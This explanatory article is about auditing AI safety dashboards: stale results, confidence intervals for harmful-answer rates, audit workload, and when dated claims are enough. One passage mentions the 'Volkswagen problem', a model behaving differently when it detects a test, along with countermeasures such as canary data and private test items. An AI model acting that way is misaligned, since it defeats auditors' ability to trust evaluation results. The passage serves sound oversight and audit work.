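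An earlier audit, GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2013), shows why an auditor has to start with a complete list of systems. The Department of Energy had reclassified several supercomputers from IT to facilities, which removed them from the dashboard. The public version was also out of date, because it had received no updates in 15 of the previous 24 months while officials prepared the president's budgets.

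These ratings were judgements about projects, not results of AI tests, and GAO did not choose a random sample. Its percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how many tiles on AI risk dashboards are stale.

### A new run for the invented tile

On 14 April, the developer finally tests the model version now in use. The revised grader flags 9 of 200 answers as harmful, or 4.5%. The fair comparison is with the 7 that the same grader flagged among the old version's answers, not with the 3 on the original tile.

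The difference between 7 and 9 harmful answers is well within chance. If both versions were equally likely to give a harmful answer, and the two runs had 16 in total, their counts would differ by two or more about 80% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 4.8, so the update could have made the system somewhat safer or considerably more dangerous.

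The tile now has a current result, but it still shouldn't be green. The 95% interval for 9 in 200 is about 2.1% to 8.4%, which extends above the developer's 5% limit. An accurate label would be "9 of 200 (4.5%), tested 14 April, current version; not yet shown to be below 5%". If the true rate is 4.5%, the developer would need about 6,600 answers to show that it is below 5%. Making the system safer might be a better option, since the developer would need only about 280 answers if the true rate were 3%.

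### What an audit can't establish

Every tile on a page can pass the audit and still measure the wrong thing. If the developer's list of five hazards doesn't include helping with fraud, 500 current tiles provide no evidence about fraud. Dempsey and colleagues compare security figures from untested controls to readings from "a broken or uncalibrated scale". Reading such a scale more often doesn't make it more accurate. Someone who knows the hazard has to judge whether the test questions represent it, because tracing numbers to logs can't show that.

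A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Lawfare's summary of an interview about AI auditing calls this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests. An auditor can confirm that a model gave 191 harmless answers without knowing whether it would have given them to real customers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies agree not to view, keep or train on an auditor's private test items without consent. The auditor can also add distinctive "canary" data to the test set, which can later reveal whether a model was trained on the set. These measures make it harder to prepare a model for a particular test, but a model could still detect that it is being tested. Monitoring real conversations avoids that problem, though the monitor will miss any harm it wasn't built to detect.

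### Audits compared with dated claims

A full audit takes a lot of staff time. If tracing and recomputing one tile takes half an hour, 299 tiles take about 150 hours, or nearly a month of one person's work, before any of the live tests. The staff who answer the auditor's questions also lose time they could spend on safety. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes "assurance fatigue" as a risk of auditing too often. Companies in other industries usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks.

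At that speed, every result the auditor sampled at the start will have passed its 30-day limit by the time the report arrives. The report can still show that the developer's process for replacing old results worked during the audit, but not that today's tiles are current. An audit report therefore needs its own date, validity period and invalidation triggers, such as a change in the software that builds the page.

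A script can reduce the work by checking every tile's test date and recomputing every score each night, which leaves people to read answers and run the live tests. But the script can fail too, so someone has to check it. NIST's *Assessing Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) Programs* offers federal agencies guidance on evaluating a monitoring programme as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an oversight body could eventually publish a live tracker of each company's auditor and recent audit conclusions, but that tracker could also go out of date.

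Many publishers don't need to make a continuous claim. They can publish a dated result, such as "9 of 200 harmful, tested 14 April, version 0320, valid until 14 May", which shows readers what happened and when to stop relying on it. Someone can check it against one set of logs in an afternoon. A dated result is the better choice for a small company, a research group or a page that compares models once a quarter.

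A continuous claim is worth maintaining when people or programs act on the status without checking the evidence. For example, a hospital's software might send patients' questions to an assistant only while the assistant's tile is green. The hospital needs to know that the tile will change in time, and a dated result can't show that. A developer with such a customer could begin with a monthly disconnection test and a yearly random sample of 60 tiles. It should promise 95% until it has checked enough tiles to support 99%.
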